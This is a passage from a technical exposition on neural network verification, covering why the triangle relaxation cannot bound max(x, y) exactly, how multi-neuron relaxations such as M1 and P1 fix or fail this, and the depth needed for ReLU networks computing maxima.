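Again the triangle relaxation of the new form is the convex hull, so the replacement can only tighten the bounds.

The last encoding in the table, y + ReLU(2z − ReLU(z)), shows the gain. On the unit square, the input v = 2z − ReLU(z) of the outer neuron lies between −2 and 1, so the upper line of its triangle is (v + 2)/3. At (1, 1) we have z = 0, and the relaxation allows the inner neuron to be 0 too. The outer neuron then has input 0 and can be as large as 2/3, which gives the output 5/3. The lemma, with γ = 2 and α = −1, gives γ′ = 0 and α′ = 1, so the composition equals ReLU(z). We can check this at z = −1, where both are 0, and at z = 1, where both are 1. Replacing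 the composition with ReLU(z) lowers the upper bound at (1, 1) from 5/3 to 3/2.

Baader and colleagues apply the lemmas layer by layer until the network has the form

b + w₁x + w₂y + α·ReLU(x − y).

The lemmas compare one value at a time, while a layer passes on many values that later neurons combine. We can check that nothing goes wrong by looking at the whole network at once. On a small square around p, take any z and any value t that the triangle allows for ReLU(z). Near p, the true value of every neuron is an affine function of x and y plus a multiple of ReLU(z). Now replace ReLU(z) by t in all of these formulas. The resulting values satisfy every constraint that the triangle relaxation puts on the original network:

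- The affine layers and the stable neurons impose only linear equations, and these still hold.
- An unstable neuron now has input γz + αt and output γ′z + α′t. The point (z, t) is a weighted average of the triangle's three corners, and at each corner t equals ReLU(z), so the neuron's input and output there are a true pair. Its new pair is the same weighted average of three true pairs. Any convex region that contains the neuron's graph must contain this average.

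So whatever output the triangle relaxation allows for the simplified network, it also allows for the original one.

### The network that remains

Shifting the square along the diagonal or rescaling it shifts or scales max(x, y) by the same amount, so we can move p to the origin and enlarge the square until it covers [−1, 1]². The simplified network must still compute max(x, y), and this determines its coefficients. At x = y = 0 the output is 0, so b = 0. For x < y the output is y, so w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. For x > y the output y + α(x − y) must equal x, so α = 1. The network is y + ReLU(x − y), whose upper bound on the unit square is 3/2, although the true maximum there is 1. The original network's bound is at least as high, so it is not exact either.

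This also limits how tight the bounds can be. Suppose a small enough square near a clean point has side w and its upper right corner at (s, s). The true range of max(x, y) on it is [s − w, s], but every network that computes the function has a computed upper bound of at least s + w/2. The computed interval is therefore at least one and a half times as wide as the true one. The one-neuron encoding achieves this factor, so it is optimal on such squares.

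### What more neurons can and can't do

The proof uses finiteness only to find a clean point. Extra depth and width don't help, because the two lemmas collapse a composition or a sum of switching neurons to one neuron. However, more neurons can make the clean squares smaller, which does reduce the worst-case error.

To see how much, we can slice max(x, y) in the same way as the absolute value, into slices of height h, where 1/h is a whole number. For k = 0, 1, …, 1/h − 1, let

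Xₖ = ReLU(x − kh), Yₖ = ReLU(y − kh),
cₖ = h − ReLU(h − Yₖ − ReLU(Xₖ − Yₖ)).

The function cₖ is the part of max(x, y) between the heights kh and (k + 1)h, so these slices add up to max(x, y) on the unit square. Let m be the maximum of max(x, y) on any box in the unit square. A slice that starts at height m or above has the upper bound 0, and every other slice has an upper bound of at most h, so the upper bounds add up to less than m + h. With 100 slices, the total exceeds m by less than 0.01 on every box.

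The slices switch along lines that cross the diagonal at multiples of h. Between two neighbouring crossings there are still clean squares, and on the smallest of them the upper bound is again too high by half the side length. Thinner slices make these squares smaller but do not remove them. An infinite network could have crossings everywhere along the diagonal, leaving no clean point, and then the argument would not apply.

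The universal approximation theorem also allows arbitrarily small errors, but its networks only approximate max(x, y), whereas the slices compute it exactly. Baader and colleagues study exact encodings partly because the approximating networks become infinitely wide as the permitted error goes to 0.

The proof needs small boxes because other neurons can tighten the bounds on large ones. For instance, capping the output of the one-neuron encoding at 1 makes the bounds exact on the unit square, but leaves the upper bound on [0, 1/2]² at 3/4 instead of 1/2.

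Even if a complete verifier supplied the exact l and u for every hidden neuron, and we used them to draw the triangles and to decide which neurons are stable, the upper bound on the small squares would still be too high by at least w/2. The check for the whole network applies here too, because it used only that each unstable neuron's region is convex and contains its true input-output pairs.

### Discs and diamonds

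The theorem is about boxes, but robustness questions sometimes use other regions around an input. The ℓp ball of radius r around a point (x₀, y₀) contains the points with

(|x − x₀|ᵖ + |y − y₀|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ r.

It is a disc for p = 2 and a diamond for p = 1, and it approaches a square as p grows.

In the version they published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Baader and colleagues added a theorem about such regions. The main theorem and its proof are the same as in the 2023 preprint by Baader and colleagues, apart from corrections such as a misprint in the definition of an inactive neuron. For the ball of radius 1/2 around (1/2, 1/2), the new calculation gives the one-neuron encoding the upper bound

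(1 + 2^(1 − 1/p))/2,

while the true maximum is 1 for every p.

| Region | p | Upper bound for y + ReLU(x − y) |
|---|---|---|
| Square | ∞ | 1.5 |
| Disc | 2 | about 1.21 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The bound is too high for every p above 1 but exact for p = 1, so Baader and colleagues use a different function in that case, the larger of (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2. This is max(x, y) rotated by 45 degrees, and the relaxation is inexact for it on a suitably placed diamond, just as it is for max(x, y) on the unit square.

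The rotation is necessary, although the theorem as stated covers max(x, y) itself for every p ≥ 1. On a diamond, y + ReLU(x − y) has exact triangle bounds wherever the diamond lies. Two of the diamond's sides are parallel to the line x = y and the other two are perpendicular to it, so the neuron's input x − y varies independently of x + y, and leaving x + y out of the relaxation doesn't loosen the bounds. On the unit square the two are linked, and the triangle relaxation doesn't account for this link. For example, if x − y is 1, x + y must also be 1.

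The added theorem covers only networks with a single neuron ReLU(x − y). For p > 1 it extends to all finite networks, because the argument above also works with a small ball around a clean point instead of a small square.

### More inputs

The impossibility extends to the maximum of more than two numbers. If a network computed the maximum of d numbers with exact triangle bounds on every box, we could fix all inputs except the first two at 0. This only changes the biases, so the resulting network would compute max(x, y) for positive x and y with exact bounds on every box. The theorem rules this out even for positive inputs, because its proof uses only a short piece of the diagonal.

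The same substitution works for a function of d inputs that depends on only two of them, such as max(x₁, x₂). By symmetry, min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y) fails too, but in its case the lower bound is too low.

Baader and colleagues state as a corollary that finite ReLU networks can't express the class of convex, monotone piecewise-linear functions of two variables precisely under the triangle relaxation. One function that fails is enough to prove this, and many others in the class have exact encodings. Affine functions do, and so does ReLU(x) + ReLU(y), which even interval bounds handle exactly on every box. The function |x − y| is not monotone, but it also has exact triangle bounds because it is a convex function of the single number x − y.

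The claim by Mao and colleagues that exactly bounded networks can represent only functions of one variable is therefore too strong. The relaxation excludes some functions of several variables, but neither they nor Baader and colleagues describe exactly which ones.

### Other relaxations

The corollary also applies to interval bounds and to DeepPoly with any choice of slopes, because these single-neuron relaxations are never tighter than the triangle relaxation.

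It doesn't cover the tightened relaxation in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, although Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call that one single-neuron too. Their formula for a neuron t = ReLU(x − y) on the unit square gives

t ≤ x and t ≤ 1 − y.

The second inequality gives y + t ≤ 1, the exact upper bound. At (1, 1) it forces t = 0, while the triangle relaxation allows t = 1/2. The corollary holds only for relaxations that use just the number z from a neuron's input.

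The result also depends on building the maximum out of ReLUs. Many image classifiers contain max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each small group of neurons, and a verifier can relax such a unit directly. Salman and colleagues include this case in their framework. On the unit square, the best concave upper bound on max(x, y) is the smaller of x + y and 1, which has the correct maximum of 1. An older upper bound for max pooling, which they quote and describe as not optimal, is x + y on this square. Its maximum is 2, compared with 3/2 for the triangle relaxation. Rewriting a max-pooling unit as y + ReLU(x − y) before running a triangle-based verifier therefore improves on the older bound but loses the exactness that a direct relaxation can offer.

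## The maximum of many numbers under multi-neuron relaxations

No network that computes max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box, because the triangle relaxation relates the neuron ReLU(x − y) only to its own input, x − y. If the constraints on this neuron can also involve y, the smallest network that computes max(x, y), which is y + ReLU(x − y), has exact bounds on every box. We can chain copies of this network to get exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs.

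### Two more inequalities

Mao and colleagues work this out on the unit square. The first affine layer computes a = x − y and b = y, the ReLU layer computes c = ReLU(a) and d = ReLU(b), and the output is c + d. Only c is unstable, since b is never negative on the square and d therefore always equals b.

For c, the triangle relaxation uses only the range −1 ≤ a ≤ 1. M1 takes the convex hull of all triples (a, b, c), so it also uses the fact that a and b are linked. Since x = a + b, the possible pairs are those with 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ a + b ≤ 1. They form a parallelogram, whose corners come from the corners of the square:

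| (x, y) | a | b | c | Output b + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The kink of c is on the line a = 0, which joins two opposite corners of the parallelogram. The graph of c therefore consists of two flat triangles, and their corners are the four points in the table. The convex hull is the tetrahedron with these corners, and its four faces are

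c ≥ 0, c ≥ a, c ≤ 1 − b, c ≤ a + b.

The third inequality gives b + c ≤ 1, the exact upper bound. Since b and c are both at least 0, the lower bound is 0, which is also exact.

The triangle relaxation does not include the last two inequalities. In terms of the inputs they are c ≤ 1 − y and c ≤ x, the same constraints that the method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues produces. The average of the two right-hand sides is (a + 1)/2, the upper line of the triangle, so ignoring b reduces the tetrahedron to the triangle.

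### Which variables have to be tied together

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) proposed k-ReLU in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* to get past the limits of the triangle relaxation. But k-ReLU groups only unstable neurons, and the network for max(x, y) has just one. The group contains only a and c, so k-ReLU gives the same relaxation as the triangle. Mao and colleagues point out that the upper bound stays at 3/2 however large k is.

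The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) behaves the other way round:

| Relaxation | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] | y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | [−1/2, 1/2] | [0, 3/2] |
| k-ReLU with k = 2 | [0, 0] | [0, 3/2] |
| M1 | [−1/2, 1/2] | [0, 1] |
| M2 | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |

M2 is the same as M1 except that its hull includes the outputs of two neurons instead of one. In the first network, the triangle relaxation treats two neuron outputs as independent, so a constraint has to involve both. In the second, it treats a neuron's output as independent of the value y that the network adds to it. A constraint on that one neuron's output is enough if it also involves y, which reaches the network's output through a stable neuron. Baader and colleagues count a relaxation as multi-neuron if it takes the hull over several neurons or considers several inputs jointly.

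We can make k-ReLU exact on the unit square by making the neurons that carry y unstable:

1/2 + ReLU(y − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − y) + ReLU(x − y).

The first three terms add up to y. On the unit square all three neurons are unstable, so k-ReLU with k = 3 can take the convex hull of the whole layer, and the upper bound is 1. But on the smaller square [1/2, 1]², the two extra neurons are stable, so k-ReLU is again no better than the triangle relaxation, and the upper bound is 5/4. M1 doesn't have this problem because it uses all inputs of the layer, whether or not their neurons are stable.

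### Every box

The tetrahedron is for the unit square, but the network y + ReLU(x − y) has exact M1 bounds on every box in that square. Its output b + c is linear in the values that the hull constrains, so the argument that joint constraints are exact for every network with one hidden layer applies. M1 is enough here because c is the only nonlinear part.

The same argument covers boxes outside the unit square where y is never negative. On the box 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, 1 ≤ y ≤ 2, for example, the true range of max(x, y) is [1, 3]. The triangle's upper bound is (x + y + 2)/2, which reaches 7/2 at (3, 2). One of the M1 constraints is c ≤ x/3 − y + 2, so the output is at most x/3 + 2 ≤ 3.

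If y can be negative, ReLU(y) does not always equal y. Writing y as ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) keeps the network correct but adds two unstable neurons when the range of y includes 0 in its interior. M1 can treat only one neuron per layer jointly, and on [−1, 1]² its upper bound is at best 3/2 instead of 1. We can avoid this by writing y as ReLU(y + B) − B, with B large enough that y + B is never negative.

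### More than two inputs

For d inputs, Mao and colleagues compute the maximum one input at a time:

u₂ = max(x₁, x₂), u₃ = max(u₂, x₃), …, u_d = max(u_{d−1}, x_d).

Each step applies the two-input network, while stable neurons pass on the remaining inputs. The network has d − 1 hidden layers with one unstable neuron in each, so M1 can treat every unstable neuron jointly with its layer's inputs.

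By the argument for two inputs, the relaxation bounds u₂ exactly by [0, 1] on the unit cube. To repeat the argument for max(u₂, x₃), Mao and colleagues use the fact that u₂ does not depend on x₃, …, x_d. Because the input region is a box, its coordinates vary independently, so the possible values of (u₂, x₃, …, x_d) also form a box. This leaves the original problem with one fewer input.

If the coordinates are linked, the possible values may not form a convex set. For example, let x₁ = t, x₂ = 1 − t and x₃ = t for t between 0 and 1. As t increases, the pair (u₂, x₃) moves in a straight line from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), then in another to (1, 1). The convex hull of this path is a triangle, which contains points such as (1, 1/2) that no input produces.

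The bounds are nevertheless exact, here and on any other convex polytope where the neurons that pass on inputs are stable. For the upper bound, the rest of the network from any layer on computes the maximum of the values it receives. This function is convex, so its maximum over the hull of a set is the same as over the set, and taking hulls doesn't raise the upper bound at any layer. For the lower bound, the constraints c ≥ 0 and c ≥ a ensure that each uᵢ is at least as large as the two numbers it compares, so the relaxed output is at least max(x₁, …, x_d) for some x in the region. The proof is shorter when the coordinates are independent, but the result doesn't require independence.

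A knockout tournament needs fewer layers. With four inputs, we compute max(x₁, x₂) and max(x₃, x₄) in parallel, then take the larger. The first layer has two unstable neurons, and M1 leaves one of them with its triangle relaxation. That pair's maximum can reach 3/2 in the relaxation, and so can the output. M2 handles both neurons and gives the exact bound 1. The chain needs more layers, but M1 is enough to bound it exactly.

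### The maximum of x, y and 0

The function max(0, x, y) differs from max(x, y) only where both inputs are negative, but one hidden layer can't compute it. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron bends the function by the same amount everywhere along a line, so the combined bend of neurons that share a line is also constant. But max(0, x, y) bends along the line x = 0 only where y is negative, because where y is positive, the function equals y near this line. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) cites a proof of this impossibility by Mukherjee and Basu (2017).

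With two hidden layers, we can write the function as

ReLU(y + ReLU(x − y)).

On [−1, 1]², we use ReLU(y + 1) − 1 to pass on y, so the network has three neurons. The M1 constraints on the inner neuron are c ≤ 1 − y and c ≤ x + 1. The outer neuron's input is v = y + c, so the first constraint gives v ≤ 1. The lower bound on v is −1. The outer neuron's triangle then gives the output range [0, 1], which is exact. With the triangle relaxation in both layers, v can be as large as 2 at (1, 1), and the output range is [0, 2].

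M1 is also exact on every smaller box, because it bounds the inner maximum exactly and the triangle relaxation of a single ReLU maps an exact input interval to the exact output interval. So the one-hidden-layer argument isn't the only way to get exact bounds from joint constraints.

### How many layers a maximum needs

The maximum of three numbers can't be computed with one hidden layer either, even on the unit cube. Fixing z = 1/2 in max(x, y, z) gives max(1/2, x, y), which has the same three-way bend as max(0, x, y). The general one-hidden-layer argument therefore doesn't apply to the maximum of more than two numbers.

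A ReLU network can compute the maximum of n numbers with ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers by comparing them in pairs, as in a tournament. Hertrich and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that no ReLU network can do it with fewer. Every piecewise-linear function of n variables can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of n + 1 affine functions, so a depth that suffices for these maxima suffices for all such functions.

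The answer depends on which weights we allow:

| Weights | Hidden layers for the maximum of n ≥ 3 numbers |
|---|---|
| Integers | exactly ⌈log₂ n⌉ |
| Decimal fractions | at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ |
| All rational numbers | exactly 2 |

*Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks* (Haase, Hertrich and Loho, 2023) proved the conjecture for integer weights. *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (Averkov, Hojny and Merkert, 2025) proved the bound for decimal fractions, meaning numbers with finitely many decimal places.

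Without these restrictions, the conjecture is false, as Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues showed in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three. In the summer of 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations* extended this to twelve numbers by solving large linear systems exactly. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, used a separate computer search to find networks for up to eight numbers. They considered it completely open whether a constant number of layers is enough for every n.

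*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proves that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of n numbers for every n, and therefore to represent every piecewise-linear function. The paper gives two proofs, and a computer checked a formal version of one.

The maximum of x₁, …, xₙ is the largest weighted average p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ, where the weights p range over a simplex. Replacing the simplex with another polytope gives another function. If the polytope is a pyramid over a parallelepiped (a skewed box), two hidden layers can compute the function, because it is the larger of a linear function and a sum of pairwise maxima. Brunck and colleagues write n! times the maximum as a signed sum of such functions plus terms from lower-dimensional polytopes, which they handle by induction.

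Dividing by n! at the end introduces weights that aren't decimal fractions. For n ≥ 10, a network with two hidden layers needs some such weights, because Averkov and colleagues' bound requires at least three hidden layers when all weights are decimal fractions. Floating-point numbers are decimal fractions, so no network with two hidden layers and floating-point weights computes the maximum of ten numbers exactly, even when evaluated without rounding.

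The known shallow networks are also wide. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) simplifies the construction and gives explicit layer widths, which for six inputs are 22 neurons in the first hidden layer and 315,872 in the second. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum of Six Numbers* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a network built specifically for six inputs, with widths of only 17 and 41. For inputs in the unit cube, the chain that M1 bounds exactly has 20 neurons in five hidden layers, and all its weights are 0, 1 or −1.

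P3 is exact on every box for every network with two hidden layers. Such a network has five layers (affine, ReLU, affine, ReLU, affine), and P3 treats the middle three jointly and loses no precision on the first and last. By Brunck and colleagues' theorem, these networks can represent every piecewise-linear function of any number of variables, so every such function has an encoding that P3 bounds exactly on every box. Before the theorem, the same argument needed more joint layers as the number of variables grew. The result doesn't give a practical verifier, because computing the hull of the middle three layers is as hard as bounding the whole network.

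## A network that no multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly

M1 bounds the maximum exactly because we could choose the network that computes it. Someone verifying an existing network can't choose it, so they need a complete relaxation. The triangle relaxation isn't complete. P1 is much tighter, which leaves open whether P1, or Pr for some larger r, is complete.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* (an earlier title of the paper that defines P1 and Pr), prove that P1 is not complete and that its error can be arbitrarily large. They extend the result to relaxations that treat any fixed fraction of the layers jointly. They call this limitation the universal convex barrier, because the barrier that Salman and colleagues described concerns only single-neuron relaxations.

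### A reachable set that is not convex

In the example that Mao and colleagues use, the input region is the square [−1, 1]². An affine layer and a ReLU layer turn it into a set that isn't convex, and the remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the two outputs u₁ and u₂ of the ReLU layer. We can get such a set with

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

The sum x₁ + x₂ ranges from −2 to 2, and at most one of u₁ and u₂ is nonzero. The reachable set, the pairs (u₁, u₂) that some input produces, therefore consists of two line segments, from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 2). On the first segment the output is |u₁ − 1| + 1, which ranges from 1 to 2. The output takes the same values on the second segment, so its true range is [1, 2].

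P1 replaces the two segments by their convex hull, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This triangle contains (1, 1), the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the output is 0. No input produces this point, but P1 includes it and therefore returns [0, 2].

P1 also includes the inputs of the ReLU layer, but this doesn't tighten the bound. At (1, 1) both inputs are 0, so the true outputs are both 0. But the hull also contains inputs (0, 0) with outputs (1, 1), which is the average of two true combinations, namely inputs (2, −2) with outputs (2, 0) and inputs (−2, 2) with outputs (0, 2). DeepPoly-0 also returns [0, 2] for this network, so the tightest layerwise relaxation gives no better bound than DeepPoly-0 here.

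A false point causes an error only if the later layers give it a value outside the true range. In the chain of pairwise maxima, false points caused no error. Here the function |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| is convex, so its upper bound of 2 is exact, but its minimum is lower on the hull than on the set.

### Why later layers can't remove the false point

P1 collects the constraints from all layers and solves them together. Constraints from later layers might therefore exclude values that the earlier constraints allow. A lemma by Mao and colleagues rules this out:

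**Lemma.** P1 allows the same set of values at layer i whether we apply it to the first i layers or to the whole network.

To see why, suppose P1 allows a value v at layer i. P1 builds the hull for layer i + 1 over all allowed values, so the hull contains v together with its true image under layer i + 1. The same holds for that image at the next layer, and so on, so running the remaining layers on v satisfies all later constraints. These constraints don't involve any layer before i, so they are compatible with the earlier values that led to v.

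Together with a second lemma, this limits how tight the bounds can be. We split the network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂, and write conv for the convex hull.

**Lemma.** On an input region X, the lower bound from P1 is at most the minimum of f₂ over conv(f₁(X)), and its upper bound is at least the maximum of f₂ over the same set.

The values that P1 allows after f₁ form a convex set that contains f₁(X), so they include its convex hull. By the first lemma, P1 also allows the output of f₂ at each of these values.

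We can therefore make P1's bound inexact by choosing an f₁ whose reachable set isn't convex and an f₂ whose minimum is at a point in the set's convex hull but outside the set. Every other layerwise relaxation also fails to bound this network exactly.

### An error of any size with one input

We don't need two inputs for this. For an interval [a, b], Mao and colleagues first rescale the input so that it runs from −1 to 1. They then compute

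u₁ = x + 1, u₂ = ReLU(x),
f = 2T·|u₁ − 1| + 2T·|u₂ − 1/2|,

where T is any positive number. As x increases, (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another to (2, 1). We can check the output on three ranges of x:

- For x ≤ 0, the output is T − 2Tx, which is at least T.
- For 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2, it is 2Tx + (T − 2Tx) = T.
- For x ≥ 1/2, it is 4Tx − T, which is at least T.

The true minimum is therefore T. But the hull contains (1, 1/2), halfway between the endpoints (0, 0) and (2, 1), and the output there is 0. By the second lemma, the lower bound from P1 is at most 0. P1 is exact for the rest of the network over the hull, and f is never negative there, so the bound is also at least 0. It is therefore 0, and the error is exactly T.

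**Theorem.** For every convex polytope X and every T > 0, there is a ReLU network whose lower bound under P1 is at least T below its true minimum on X, and another whose upper bound is at least T above its true maximum.

We use −f for the upper bound. If X has several dimensions, the first layer keeps one coordinate in which X has positive width and drops the rest. The theorem tacitly assumes that such a coordinate exists, since P1 is always exact on a single point.

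The function in this construction is harmless. It is convex, with slopes −2T, 0 and 4T, so we can also compute it with one hidden layer:

T + 2T·ReLU(−x) + 4T·ReLU(x − 1/2).

For T = 1, the two networks have these bounds on [−1, 1], where the true range is [1, 3]:

| Relaxation | Two hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | [0, 6] | [1, 5] |
| DeepPoly-0 | [0, 3] | [1, 3] |
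| Triangle | [0, 3] | [1, 3] |
| P1 | [0, 3] | [1, 3] |
| P3 | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |

DeepPoly-0 is exact for one network, while the much tighter P1 isn't exact for the other, so the difficulty of the function doesn't explain why P1 fails.

The failure also depends on the region. On a smaller interval [−s, s], the chord between the endpoints of the path is lower, and the error falls to Ts. If 0 isn't inside the interval, the path is a single straight segment and P1 is exact. The theorem constructs a different network for each region, not a single network on which P1 fails on every region.

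### Relaxations that span several layers

P3 is exact in the table because it is exact for every network with two hidden layers. To make it inexact, Mao and colleagues insert identity layers, which copy their input unchanged, between the two parts of the network. An affine layer can do this with the identity matrix as its weights. A ReLU layer does it here too, because u₁ and u₂ are never negative.

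With three identity layers, no three consecutive layers include both the layer that produces u = (u₁, u₂) and a layer that does anything but copy it. To show that P3 then allows the output 0, we assign a value to every variable in the network:

1. Up to the last copy of u, each variable gets the average of its values in two true runs, one from x = −1 and one from x = 1. The input is then 0, and u and all its copies are (1, 1/2).
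2. From there on, we run the remaining layers exactly. The output is 0.

This assignment satisfies the constraints on every group of three consecutive layers. If a group starts before u, it ends at one of the copies, so all its values are averages of the same two true runs and therefore lie in the hull. If a group starts at u or later, its values form a true run from a starting value that the relaxation already allows.

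The same argument works for any r, with r identity layers. It also works if r grows with the depth of the network. Let the relaxation treat a fixed fraction α < 1 of all L layers jointly, so that r is αL rounded down (and at least 1). Each identity layer that we add increases L by 1 but αL only by α, so after enough additions there are at least r identity layers. If the original network has L₁ + L₂ layers in its two parts, Mao and colleagues make the total depth

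L = max(1/α, (L₁ + L₂ + 1)/(1 − α)), rounded up.

For the one-input network, the first part has two layers and the second has three:

| Fraction α | Total layers | Layers treated jointly | Identity layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 594 | 595 |

**Theorem.** For every α < 1, every T > 0 and every convex polytope X, there is a network on which the tightest relaxation that treats a fraction α of the layers jointly has an error of at least T.

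The bounds are exact for α = 1, so the threshold on the fraction of layers is sharp. A relaxation can still be exact without spanning every layer. If a network of L layers starts and ends with an affine layer, P with r = L − 2 is already exact, because relaxing affine layers loses no precision. For 600 layers this is a fraction of about 0.997. The fraction approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, which is consistent with no fixed α < 1 being enough for all depths.

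We first fix the fraction and then build a network that the corresponding relaxation does not bound exactly. Every network is bounded exactly by some Pr, because its depth is finite and r can be as large as that depth.

### Relative error

The theorems so far concern the absolute error, which we can always increase by scaling the output. An error of 1,000 may not matter much if the output varies by 2,000. In the one-input network, the true range is [T, 3T] and P1 returns [0, 3T], so the computed interval is 1.5 times as wide as the true one for every T.

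Mao and colleagues therefore also prove that the ratio of the two widths can be as large as we like. On [−1, 1], they take u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(1 − x), so that (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 2) to (0, 1) and then to (1, 0). The function

h(u₁, u₂) = u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

is 0 on this whole path, since u₁ = 0 on the first segment and u₁ + u₂ = 1 on the second. At (1/2, 1), the midpoint of the two ends, it is 1/4, which is its maximum over the hull. A ReLU network can't compute h exactly, but it can approximate 8T·h to within 1/2. The true outputs then lie in an interval of width at most 1, while the interval from P1 has a width of at least 2T − 1. For T > 1, this is more than T times as wide. Identity layers extend the result to relaxations that span a fixed fraction of the depth.

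We can avoid the approximation by replacing h with the smaller of u₁ and u₁ + u₂ − 1, which is piecewise-linear and also 0 on the path. It equals

u₁ − ReLU(1 − u₂).

On [−1, 1], u₂ = 1 − x, so this is the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) again, but it computes the second ReLU one layer after the first. P1 bounds the original network exactly by [0, 0], but it returns [0, 1/2] for the delayed version because the function equals 1/2 at the false point (1/2, 1). The true range is a single point, so the relative error is infinite.

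### Sigmoid, tanh and other activations

For P1, Mao and colleagues extend the barrier to every continuous activation function that isn't a polynomial. Networks with such an activation can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, so they can approximate both parts of the ReLU construction.

The first part's reachable set must stay nonconvex under the approximation. Suppose some point in the convex hull of the original reachable set is at distance Δ from that set. If the approximation moves every output by at most ε, the reachable set and its hull each move by at most ε, because taking convex hulls never increases the distance between two sets. Some point of the new hull is therefore at least Δ − 2ε from the new reachable set, which is Δ/2 when ε = Δ/4. The second part then approximates a large multiple of the distance to such a point.

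Relaxations that span several layers need a different argument, because a sigmoid layer can't copy its input exactly. The padding argument needs the false point to remain the exact average of two true runs in every layer, so an approximate copy isn't good enough. Mao and colleagues solve this for activation functions σ with two properties:

- σ never maps two different numbers to the same value.
- There are numbers a < b with midpoint m for which σ(m) is the average of σ(a) and σ(b).

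Sigmoid, tanh, arctan and softsign (t/(1 + |t|)) qualify. They are strictly increasing, and their graphs are symmetric about the point at t = 0, so we can take a = −1, b = 1 and m = 0. For the sigmoid, σ(−1) + σ(1) = 1 and σ(0) = 1/2.

Suppose two points are reachable but their midpoint is not. An affine layer can send the first point to a in every coordinate and the second to b, which sends the midpoint to m. The activation turns these into σ(a), σ(b) and σ(m), and σ(m) is still the average of the other two. A second affine layer maps them back to a, b and m, and we can repeat this any number of times. Every step is reversible, so the midpoint's image never becomes reachable. At the end, a small network approximates a multiple of the squared distance to that image. Its output is at most T/2 there and at least 3T/2 at every reachable point.

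ReLU lacks the first property because it maps all negative numbers to 0, but identity layers solve this problem. GELU also lacks it, because it dips below 0 and comes back up. Softplus lacks the second property because it is strictly convex. For GELU and softplus, the proofs therefore cover only layerwise relaxations. The conference poster by Mao and colleagues states the barrier more broadly, for every non-polynomial activation and every convex relaxation with finite resources.

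### What the barrier rules out

The theorems are about completeness. They don't show that any function is impossible to bound exactly with P1. In the one-input example, P1 is exact for the network with one hidden layer that computes the same function. It is also exact for the original network if we split the interval at 0 and bound each half separately.

These results also don't show how loose multi-neuron relaxations are on trained networks. Salman and colleagues measured this for the triangle relaxation. The networks here are built by hand so that the output is smallest exactly at a false point. There is no particular reason to expect this of networks trained on ordinary data, though it isn't ruled out.

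The poster concludes that the barrier "discourages sacrificing computational efficiency for improved precision beyond current methods", but this doesn't follow. Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation also have unlimited worst-case errors, yet the triangle relaxation is far more useful on many networks. In their survey of earlier work, Mao and colleagues themselves report that a verifier performed better overall when it applied multi-neuron constraints before splitting the problem into cases.

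The identity layers are the weakest part of the result for relaxations that span several layers. A verifier can merge consecutive affine layers into one and remove a ReLU layer whose inputs are never negative. This turns the padded one-input network back into the original five layers, which P3 bounds exactly. This objection is weaker for sigmoid networks, because the layers that carry the false point are nonlinear and such a clean-up doesn't remove them. Exact verification is NP-complete, so we can't expect a fast clean-up followed by a fast relaxation to be exact for every network. The barrier is a separate limit, because it holds even if computing all the convex hulls takes no time.

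The barrier applies to only some practical methods. Mao and colleagues classify k-ReLU and its successor PRIMA as looser versions of P1, so it applies to both. They classify a 2022 method by Huan Zhang and others, which adds linear constraints across arbitrary layers, as a looser version of the full convex hull. The theorem about fixed fractions doesn't apply to such a method if its constraints can span the entire network. Complete verifiers that split the problem into cases aren't affected, since they don't rely on a single relaxation of the whole region.

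### From a claim of completeness to a barrier

An early version of the paper claimed the opposite. It presented two multi-neuron relaxations as complete verifiers for ReLU networks and concluded that exact bounds no longer required computationally intensive case splitting. It included a theorem that Mk is exact for every network with at most k unstable neurons in each hidden layer.

The delayed version of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is a counterexample. It has one unstable neuron in each hidden layer, so M1 would return [0, 0] if the claim were true. But M1 is never tighter than P1, which returns [0, 1/2].

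The mistake is in the lemma that ReLU layers map convex polytopes to convex polytopes. Its proof assumes that a ReLU layer maps a polytope to the part of it where no coordinate is negative. In this section's first example, the inputs to the ReLU layer form the segment from (−2, 2) to (2, −2). The only point on it without a negative coordinate is (0, 0), but the ReLU layer maps the segment to two segments that meet at a right angle.

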